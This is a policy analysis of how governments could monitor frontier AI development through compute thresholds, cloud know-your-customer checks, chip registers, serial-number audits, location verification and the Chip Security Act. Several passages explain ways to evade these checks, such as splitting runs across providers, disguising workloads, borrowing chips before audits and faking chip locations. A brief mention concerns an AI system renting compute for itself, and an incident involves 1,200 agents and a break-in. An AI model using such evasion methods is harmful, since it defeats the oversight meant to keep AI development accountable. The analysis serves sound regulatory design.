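The largest training runs have meanwhile grown. In September 2024 BIS wrote that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". By November 2026, New York had told OpenAI and Anthropic to register under a law that applies only to developers above the same threshold. If chips keep getting cheaper, the threshold will also cover companies whose models are no longer unusual. A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering too many developers, and it can still miss a dangerous model that falls below it.

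How the reporting threshold should change over time depends on what the government wants to learn. If it wants to track frontier developers, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs, but if it wants to know about every model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering thresholds also applies to the compute threshold. Yet the bill directs the Under Secretary to set that threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could help someone make a biological weapon, the bill's criteria would call for a lower threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

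A reporting threshold can be useful even if it misses smaller companies. The largest developers also benefit from better algorithms and have more chips, so they will usually reach a new capability first, and their reports would often give the government its first warning. That warning would be less useful if smaller companies could reproduce the capability within months, as the faster estimate implies.

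A second weakness is that all these thresholds cover only the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it afterwards. Barnett notes that "reasoning" models become more capable when they run for longer on a problem. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a learned number) for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. A model with 100 billion parameters could therefore generate about 500 trillion tokens with 10²⁶ operations, and none of those operations would count towards a training threshold.

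Running a model can easily use more compute than training it. A company that trains a model for 29 days and runs it on the same cluster for the other 336 days of the year uses more than 11 times as many operations for running as for training, if utilization stays the same. Growth in the industry's spending on running models is harder to establish than algorithmic progress, because developers seldom publish how they divide their chips between training and running models. Officials would have learned nothing from a training threshold about what the 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident were doing.

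Barnett sees some reason for optimism because models that become dangerous only when run on a great deal of compute may need large clusters that the government already monitors. But the government would have to know where those clusters are, and current law does not require anyone to report their locations.

### Adjustable thresholds and spending tests

The simplest remedy is to let officials raise or lower the threshold. BIS expected to update its thresholds as technology advanced. It mentioned that updates might limit how many companies were covered, but not that they would be needed to cover more efficient models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.7 at the slowest rate and 7.5 at the fastest.

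Officials also cannot keep lowering a threshold forever. One H100 at 40% utilization performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. At the slower rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take only that many in about eight years; at the faster rate, in a little over two. A threshold low enough to cover that training run would apply to anyone who could run one such chip for a year. Barnett considers compute-based governance likely to be infeasible once a single consumer processor is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before then, a falling threshold would cover universities and small companies that pose little danger.

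A spending test avoids the need to predict algorithmic progress. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes such a test in the version of the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. That version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a frontier model or its output, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The $5 million test addressed cheaper training, since distillation can copy a capability for much less than it cost to create. The final law replaced the spending tests for large developers with the revenue test, and its 10²⁶ threshold appears to exclude most small distilled models.

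The original test for large models would have lost its effect as computing prices fell. At the earlier hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, running 100,000 H100s for 29 days costs about $139 million. If that price dropped by 30%, the same run would cost about $97 million and no longer qualify, even though it used the same number of operations.

Revenue is an even less direct measure. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but has no revenue would not be a large developer under the laws of New York or California, whatever models it trained. New York would still require it to report critical incidents and to publish a basic report when it released a frontier model, but not to register.

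The FRONTIER Act's spending test applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer, meaning one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could spend $10 billion on a series of models of 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and remain outside the bill. To make up for a compute threshold that becomes less effective over time, the bill would have to cover any company that met either the compute test or the spending test.

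### Reporting stocks of chips

Hardware reports avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on what a company trains. Barnett argues that governments should at least require developers to report their hardware stockpiles, AI capabilities and incidents. He does not specify how many chips should trigger a report or what the report should contain.

In his 2024 comments on the BIS rule, Chaudhry proposed a national register of large clusters that would list the individual processors in them. Data centers would report the models and numbers of their chips, and chipmakers would report large purchases and the identity of the buyers. Companies with covered clusters would report resales of significant numbers of chips, and developers would identify the hardware they used for each covered training run. An official could then compare the chipmaker's record of a sale with the data center's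 record of what arrived.

The register would still need a suitable minimum cluster size. Chaudhry adopted the executive order's definition of a cluster, which sets a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, so the register would leave out a cluster of 50,000 H100s. His separate proposal for data centers has no stated minimum and might cover those chips.

A better trigger would be the total computing power that a company and its affiliates hold. Suppose a company owns five separate clusters of 50,000 H100s. No cluster exceeds 10²⁰ operations per second, but the company has 250,000 chips. Each cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, and all five together could do it in about 12 days if the company found a way to train across them efficiently. Under a company-wide threshold of 50,000 chips, the company would have to report every site.

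Algorithmic progress would eventually make this threshold too high as well, since a dangerous model might one day need only 100 chips. But the register would still have some value. According to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, so a register of large holders would cover most of it from the start. He also warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly and that even a small untracked share could be enough for a large training run. Governments may add to that share by leaving military data centers off the register or by stockpiling chips before an expected ban.

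A useful entry would be short, listing the model and number of chips, their address, the speed of the network between them, the owner, the main users and any changes since the last report. A company needs most of this information anyway to run and insure a data center. The exception is the names of the users. A developer that owns its chips can supply these itself, but for rented chips they have to come from the tenant or the cloud provider.

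## What cloud providers can see and report

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can name the user and give officials an account to compare with the developer's own. Providers usually charge by the chip and the hour, so they have to know which customer has which chips and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the records they already keep for billing, fraud detection and running their services: the type and number of chips, the hours of use, the layout of the network between the chips, and the power and network capacity used. A provider can collect all of this without reading a customer's data.

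A company that only houses other people's servers sees less than a cloud provider, and may know little beyond the tenant's name, floor space and electricity use. An advisory on Mondaq, written before the export rule of November 2026, warned such hosts that they could be liable for restricted chips that a tenant or sub-tenant brings in. It recommended that they find out which chips they house, who owns them, who uses them and what for.

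Each provider's records also cover only the compute it supplies itself, so if a developer rents from three companies, none of them sees the total.

### A know-your-customer scheme, step by step

Banks in the United States must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that supply large amounts of compute.

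Their scheme would apply only above a threshold, which they suggest initially setting near the compute used to train GPT-4. To apply it, providers would convert chip-hours into operations. At the sustained speed assumed in the earlier examples, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of GPT-4's size takes about 14 million chip-hours and a run of 10²⁶ operations about 69 million. A customer that orders 20,000 H100s for six months buys about 87 million chip-hours. But the provider does not know how efficiently the customer will use the chips. At their theoretical maximum speed, 10²⁶ operations would take only 28 million chip-hours, so a law would have to specify which speed to assume.

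The customer would then have to prove its identity with incorporation papers, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. The provider would check these against government registries. Egan and Heim add that such checks could stop an AI system from renting chips for itself, because a provider would deal only with real legal entities. The checks would not stop an AI system that used its developer's account or stolen credentials.

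Beneficial owners come next. Egan and Heim use the Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it. They expect customers to have this information ready because banks already ask for it. Checking it may be harder. The Treasury began collecting ownership details from companies in January 2024 but exempted American ones in March 2025.

The customer would also describe in general terms what it wants the compute for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer sublets it to. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a stated purpose is hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. These providers would have to check the stated purpose against the size and layout of the order and later patterns of use.

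Providers would report only customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs would include being on the Entity List, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. An American developer with known investors and an ordinary-sized order might therefore appear in the provider's files but not in any report. A government that wanted to know what every frontier developer rents would have to require providers to report every customer that crosses the compute threshold.

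Finally, the provider could refuse a customer or cut it off. Egan and Heim consider this a major advantage over export controls, because a provider can end remote access at any time, while a government cannot recall an exported chip. The provider would record each refusal, but the customer could try elsewhere.

### Lessons from banking

A developer could hide the size of a training run from cloud providers by splitting it between them. If it divided its 87 million chip-hours equally between two providers, neither would see enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations. It would not need a fast link between them, because it could train a model for three months at one provider, save it, and continue at the other. Some bank customers used a similar method, splitting their money into smaller sums because banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and Congress made this a crime.

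Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers, but note that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and they ask the government for guidance. Alternatively, every provider could send its totals to a government office, which could add them up without showing any company its rivals' customer lists. Providers could also begin their checks well below the threshold. In this example, both providers would notice the customer if they had to act at a quarter of the threshold, or about 17 million chip-hours.

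Bank reporting also worked badly until regulators enforced it. Egan and Heim describe low compliance from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. They cite an estimate that compliance cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, but they expect a compute scheme to cost much less because it would cover a few customers of a few large providers. That is plausible if the threshold is high, but costs would rise if the government kept lowering it to keep up with more efficient training.

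### Telling training from other work

Training a large model usually produces a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then exchange results and begin the next round together. The provider sees weeks of high power use and heavy traffic between the chips, but relatively little traffic to the outside. A model that serves the public often runs on many smaller groups of chips that work independently. Their power use rises and falls with demand, and they receive requests and send answers all day.

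Software can detect some of these differences. Ansari reports that classifiers built with data such as records from an MIT supercomputer identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They used measurements of power, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips were. But they were distinguishing AI training from other computing, so the result does not show how well they would distinguish training a model from running it. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across providers.

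Training a model and running one can also look alike to a cloud provider. In reinforcement learning, the developer runs the model many times to produce attempts to score, so much of the work looks like ordinary use. Running a finished model overnight on millions of documents can look like training because it keeps the chips just as steadily busy. A developer could try to hide a training run by varying its load to imitate public demand, but this would slow the run down.

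Even a perfect classifier for training would miss the capability a model gains from running for longer, and training thresholds miss it too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass but might take only 10²⁴ when it can try many times. The smaller training run needs about 700,000 chip-hours, a hundredth of what the larger one needs, and the rest of the computation happens when someone uses the model.

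Identifying those users is harder than identifying a customer that orders a cluster. They send huge numbers of small requests, often automatically, and one person can spread them over many accounts. The company that serves the model can see the accounts, but its cloud provider may see only that the company's chips are busy. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes more on users' privacy than monitoring training runs.

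### False alarms

Even a classifier much better than today's would produce mostly false alarms, because concealed training runs are presumably rare. Suppose five of a provider's 10,000 customers are hiding a large run, and the classifier catches 99% of hidden runs but wrongly flags 1% of other customers. It would find about five hidden runs and flag about 100 innocent customers, so only about one alarm in 21 would be genuine.

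| Test | Customers tested | Hidden runs found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 10,000 | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | The 200 largest | 5 | 2 | 72% |

If an analyst needs 20 hours per alarm to read the contracts and question the customer, the 105 alarms in the first row would take 2,100 hours, or about a year's work for one person. If monthly testing flagged different customers each time, it would need about 12 analysts, or about 60 with the test in the second row. It would need fewer if the same customers were flagged repeatedly, since an analyst could clear them once and note the reason.

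For the 100 innocent customers, an alarm means questions about projects they may want to keep secret. Suspending service before investigating could do them much more harm. A weather forecaster, for example, could lose access to its chips because a simulation resembled training. An alarm of this kind justifies asking a customer for an explanation, but is too weak to justify suspending its service.

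Providers can avoid most false alarms by using billing records to limit the test to their largest customers. Few customers rent the tens of millions of chip-hours that a run of 10²⁶ operations requires. If only 200 do, and all five hidden runs belong to them, the same test produces two false alarms instead of 100. This works only if identity and ownership checks have shown the provider which accounts belong together, because a developer that spreads its run over 50 apparently unrelated companies may drop out of the largest 200.

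### American rules on cloud customers

The main American measures concern foreign customers. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify their foreign customers' identities. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. The proposal drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order and President Trump's January 2021 order on cyberattacks. Trump later revoked Biden's order but left his own in place. No final rule appears to have followed. Ansari calls Biden's order a functional precedent for identity checks, but that description seems too strong if providers never had to carry them out.

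The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over rented compute. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the department could require licences for remote access that could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House has passed the bill, but it was not law when the November rule came out. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three other chip bills to the annual defence package. The remote access bill will expire unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

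*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the sender knows that the center supplies, or will supply, a significant amount of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran.

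The limit is low enough that 758 H100s exceed it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), whereas the 2024 reporting proposal started at about 100,000. At the speed assumed above, 758 chips would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centers that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that renting through an intermediary does not avoid it either. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers a permitted customer that uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.

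Chip sellers must now check the tenants of the data centers they supply by obtaining evidence of each data center's own checks, including whether any tenant has restricted owners. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives data centers a strong reason to answer, since they may otherwise get no chips. But the seller has an incentive to approve the sale, and it is judging tenants it has never met from paperwork.

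After the chips are delivered, an operator that begins to supply a restricted company above the limit needs its own licence, even if it did not import them. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to comply. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which providers find hardest to verify.

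WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Commerce Department has the legal authority for the rule. The department had previously advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It now argues in the rule that putting chips to a prohibited use counts as a transfer of the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the department's claims about earlier deals contestable. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

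The larger limitation for monitoring AI developers is that the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, so even a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia falls outside it. Suppliers must send Commerce detailed monthly reports on chips they ship, under an exemption from a separate licence requirement, to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. No law appears to require the same information about American companies' chips in the United States.

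### Developers that supply themselves

Customer checks assume that the supplier and the customer are different companies. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so no outside provider records what it uses. OpenAI operates and helps fund Stargate, which builds data centers for it. Other providers are separate from the customer but own a stake in it, as Google does in Anthropic. Such a provider may keep accurate records but be reluctant to report a company it has invested in, whether or not the stake is large enough to make the two affiliates.

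Egan and Heim noticed this problem and suggested that technology companies might monitor their own compute use and keep the records that a know-your-customer scheme would require, but they left the details to further research. Self-monitoring would add little work, since a company that shares a large cluster among its own teams already has to schedule their jobs. The records would also give inspectors something to examine later. But the developer's employees would decide what to record and when to raise an alarm. At OpenAI, on-call staff saw a security alert weeks before the main Hugging Face break-in and let the evaluation continue.

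Outside assessors would reduce that conflict of interest. Kasanmascheff reports that the revised outline of the FRONTIER Act would lower the spending threshold for continuous outside assessment from $10 billion over 36 months to $5 billion. Assessors would work on site with access to internal models and staff. Developers would choose them at first, and Commerce would choose them once enough were licensed. They would judge controls on catastrophic risks, but Kasanmascheff's account does not mention records of chip use. Congress could add access to those records without creating another inspectorate.

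Chip sellers and electricity suppliers can provide evidence that the developer does not control. A seller knows how many chips it delivered, but not what they are running. Google designs its own AI chips, so officials would have to get those delivery figures from the factory that makes them. An electricity supplier can see that a large site is busy, but Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate or financial modelling, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates for this method. Small training runs would be hard to detect in a large site's total power use. Training BLOOM, an openly available language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly 0.1% of what the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would use.

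Meters built into the chips would be more direct. The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that schedule, they would be in wide use by the early 2030s at best.

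Until then, an assessor could apply a simple form of material accounting to compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the developer's records account for 50 million, the developer has to explain the other 22 million, enough to train a model of GPT-4's size. The chips may have been idle or under repair, and the electricity supplier's figures would help show whether they were. This comparison would not reveal a training run recorded as something else, so the assessor would also have to examine a sample of the recorded jobs.

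## Checking that chips are where they are said to be

To compare a developer's job records with its available chip-hours, an assessor needs to know how many chips the developer has. That number usually comes from the developer. Ansari writes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

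Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor use, verify claims or enforce limits, and rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms that would reveal the most are the least developed, so for now an overseer has to rely mainly on records, images and visits.

### Sales and customs records

Paperwork is the least intrusive check. Officials collect customs declarations and the delivery lists of the chipmaker and server makers. They add deliveries to a company's opening stock, then subtract the chips it has sold or scrapped. If a new developer has received 100,000 chips, resold 4,000 and scrapped 1,500, it should have 94,500 left.

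*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives this method its top rating for readiness, meaning that it faces no technological hurdles. Much of the information already exists. A pending bill would require companies involved in producing, selling or transferring AI chips to answer the government's questions about the chips, and the Congressional Budget Office expects those companies to have the answers readily available (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

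Sales records are unreliable if anyone in the supply chain lies. Lau and colleagues note that Megaspeed, the Singapore company alleged to have helped supply restricted chips to China, was a major Nvidia customer. Nvidia's records would presumably have shown ordinary sales to a company in Singapore. A supplier's staff could also falsify the records. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

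Customs records add little information about a developer inside the United States. The importer may be a server maker that has not yet found a buyer, and a later sale from one American company to another does not go through customs.

### Satellite images and power use

Satellite images can reveal a large data center without anyone's cooperation. The research organisation Epoch AI already uses them, together with permits and company announcements, to estimate the power capacity of the largest AI data centers. The cooling equipment outside a building helps indicate its power capacity, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. Ansari says infrared images can expose an undeclared site by its heat, and rates power monitoring as deployable now for rough detection.

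The result is a range of possible chip counts. A site whose servers draw 128 megawatts could hold the 100,000 H100s of the earlier example. It could instead hold about 77,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which draw roughly 120 kilowatts per rack of 72 and together would be nearly twice as fast as the H100s. The building may also be half empty, or several companies may share it.

Electricity records also put a rough upper limit on how much training a site could have done. At the speed assumed earlier, the 100,000-chip cluster uses about 89 gigawatt-hours over the 29 days it needs for 10²⁶ operations. If the site's meter shows half that amount for the month, the cluster probably did not complete such a run. A reading of the full amount would not prove that it did, because the chips may have been doing something else.

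This evidence is best at detecting whole undeclared sites. A developer that declares three data centers would have trouble hiding a fourth of the same size. But if it removed 1,000 chips from a cluster of 100,000, the site's power use would fall by about 1.3 megawatts, or 1%, which is less than it normally varies with workload.

### Serial-number audits

An audit can detect losses of that size. The inspector starts with the developer's list of serial numbers and rack positions, draws a random sample from it after arriving, and looks for each chip in the sample. Barnett and colleagues gave periodic data center inspections the top rating for readiness, the same rating they gave shipment records.

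The sample can be small. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The total number of chips hardly affects this result, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of chips missing | Missing from a cluster of 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 finds at least one absence | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
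|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |

A missing chip may have been sent for repair rather than stolen, so the inspector has reason to ask for the repair record and, if there is none, to count every chip. Even if no chip in the sample is missing, just under 1% of all the chips could be. That loss is tolerable at a single site of 100,000 H100s, because 1,000 of them would need about eight years to complete 10²⁶ operations. But at a company with a million chips, 1% is 10,000, enough to complete the same number of operations in less than ten months.

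The inspector also has to spread the sample across many servers, because thieves are likely to take whole ones. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers covers 304 chips with much less walking, but if 1% of the servers are gone, that sample has only a 32% chance of including a missing server.

Reading serial numbers from a screen is faster than opening servers, but a dishonest operator could program the screen to list chips that are not there. To check the list, the inspector can open a few machines or have each chip sign a random number with a secret key that its maker built into it.

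To find chips that the developer left off its list, the inspector has to choose racks at random and check whether the chips in them are on the list, because a sample drawn from the list can include only declared chips. This method works only in buildings that the inspector knows about and may enter.

An operator that knows the date of a visit can also borrow chips from another site. A thousand chips fill 125 eight-chip servers, which a few trucks could carry. Inspectors can avoid counting the same chips twice by visiting both sites on the same day, arriving unannounced, or leaving seals that show whether anyone has moved a server. Unannounced visits are the simplest option, but they require a legal right of entry.

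### Signals from the chip

A chip can also help to prove its own location. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which a seller of location-checking software co-wrote, explains that AI chips can't find their position by satellite as phones do, because they have no receiver and the signals rarely reach the inside of a data center. The alternative is to measure how long a message takes to travel.

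A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took.

A signal in fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The chip may be much closer, because cables seldom run straight and network equipment adds delay. A radio link could carry the signal faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious overseer would allow for 1,500 km.

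Whether reply times can locate a chip precisely enough depends on the geography. Hainan, the closest Chinese province to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China even if the smuggler has a faster radio link. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, or 0.9 if the smuggler might have a radio link, and many chips that really are in Vietnam would fail to answer that quickly.

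An operator can easily delay a reply, which makes a chip look further away than it is, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Forwarding the message to a distant chip does not help a smuggler, because the detour adds time. To make a distant chip look close, the smuggler has to extract the chip's key, or deceive the software that uses it, and then answer from a machine near the landmark.

Critics think it will often be possible to fool location checks for chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that these checks can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. It adds that methods in which the chip reports its own position, or infers it from the layout of the network, are especially easy to fool.

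The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* acknowledges that checks run purely in software or firmware (the basic software built into a device) are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But it argues that they are still a strong, cheap deterrent, because a smuggler equipping a large data center would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. That seems right if smugglers have to defeat each chip separately. If one software flaw worked on every chip, faking thousands of locations would take little more work than faking one.

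Timing checks are more developed than some ratings suggest. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled location tracking their lowest rating, which they reserve for ideas without a working prototype. Their example was a secure hardware module that no chipmaker had built, but timing checks can use security features that chips already have. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers of the method have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s. A demonstration by cooperative engineers does not show how well the method would work against a smuggler.

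A missing reply is harder to interpret than a late one, because the chip may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in another country. Some legitimate data centers are cut off from outside networks for security, so their chips can never respond. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, suggests on-site audits for these data centers instead.

### Hardware that attests to its own use

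Location checks do not show what a chip is doing. An H100 can already sign a report that identifies the chip and the firmware it is running, which helps customers confirm that nobody has altered the machine they rent. The report does not show whether the chip spent the past month training a model. To show that, the chip would have to record its own work and sign the record.

Ansari compares several designs. One scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and can switch off essential circuits if there is no valid licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but all of them are exposed on the chip's surface.

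Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case to monitor every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip. It could count operations without double-counting. A single case is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who opened it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip down.

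The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing operation counters, but Ansari considers this the weakest design against a dishonest owner. He suggests using the counters first for domestic regulation, where companies have reason to cooperate, and keeping guarantee processors for situations that need more assurance.

He also argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is what nuclear inspectors expect of their seals. This standard suits a domestic developer better than a hostile state, because a state may expel the inspector, while a company with customers, investors and a known address has much to lose if an inspector finds a broken seal.

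A signed count would still leave the purpose of the work uncertain, because a developer could perform 10²⁶ operations by training a model or by answering customers' questions. Older chips without trustworthy meters would also stay in use for years, so a developer could report honestly on its new chips and train on its old ones.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks mandatory for AI chips sent abroad. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead it in the House. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, says it was introduced on 15 May 2025 and that Senator Tom Cotton leads a Senate companion, S. 1705.

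The original *Chip Security Act*, published by the Office of Representative Huizenga (2025), defined a "chip security mechanism" only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure. An August 2025 version on the House Rules Committee's website (2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version on 26 March 2026, by 42 to 0 according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. ZDNet Korea describes this version as light regulation that does not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown.

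Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised text for the annual defence bill in June. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to choose mechanisms that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip to a country under an American arms embargo, or to any other country that the Secretary names. The permitted mechanisms are:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
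- periodic statements by a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another body that the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed signals to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

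The Secretary could vary the requirements by region and company. A cloud company in a country known for smuggling might have to use timed signals, while an American company's data center in Europe might only have to file statements.

The option of filing statements matters most for American AI developers. It would let a developer with a data center in Malaysia vouch for its own chips, as long as the Secretary was satisfied that the developer kept continuous and secure control of them, including during repair and disposal. Such statements may be adequate against smuggling, since an American company would risk severe penalties by sending chips to China, but they are a much weaker check on the developer itself.

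Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. The initial mechanisms must use techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law. This favours audits, statements and timed signals over new metering hardware.

The deadlines run from that day. The dates here assume that the President signs the bill on 31 December 2026 and that the deadlines stay as they were in June.

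| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required for exported chips | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Last date to require the stronger mechanisms from that assessment | 4 years | 31 December 2030 |

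The Secretary could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information for it. This record would be the closest thing in American law to a register of chips, but the text does not require the Secretary to keep it.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to create work for about ten full-time employees at BIS and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, handling licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. It does not include a team of government inspectors, so companies or private auditors would presumably do most of the audits.

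### Objections to the bill

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the Act's "periodic" audits do not have to be random or unannounced. With advance notice, an operator could bring in borrowed chips or move incriminating equipment out before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise and read the committee's version, but the June text uses the same wording. The Secretary could still require unannounced visits by rule, since "periodic" does not rule them out.

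Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms and one year to assess stronger ones. Those deadlines were later extended to one year and two years, though Commerce could act sooner. Rehman suspects that industry pressure caused the extensions, but offers no evidence beyond the timing. Commerce also originally had to require any improvements it found appropriate, and can now choose whether to do so.

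The June text also loosened a reporting requirement. In the committee's version quoted by Rehman, the final rule had to require companies to report chips whose mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted them, including cases of tampering. The June text says only that the rule "may include" this duty. If the final rule omits it, a company could learn that thousands of chips had stopped responding and have no duty under the rule to tell anyone.

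The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and in March 2026 called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia responded differently in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

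Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, acknowledged that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. But its later conduct supports his account. Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. It is now difficult to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it is still reasonable to call it untested against a determined smuggler.

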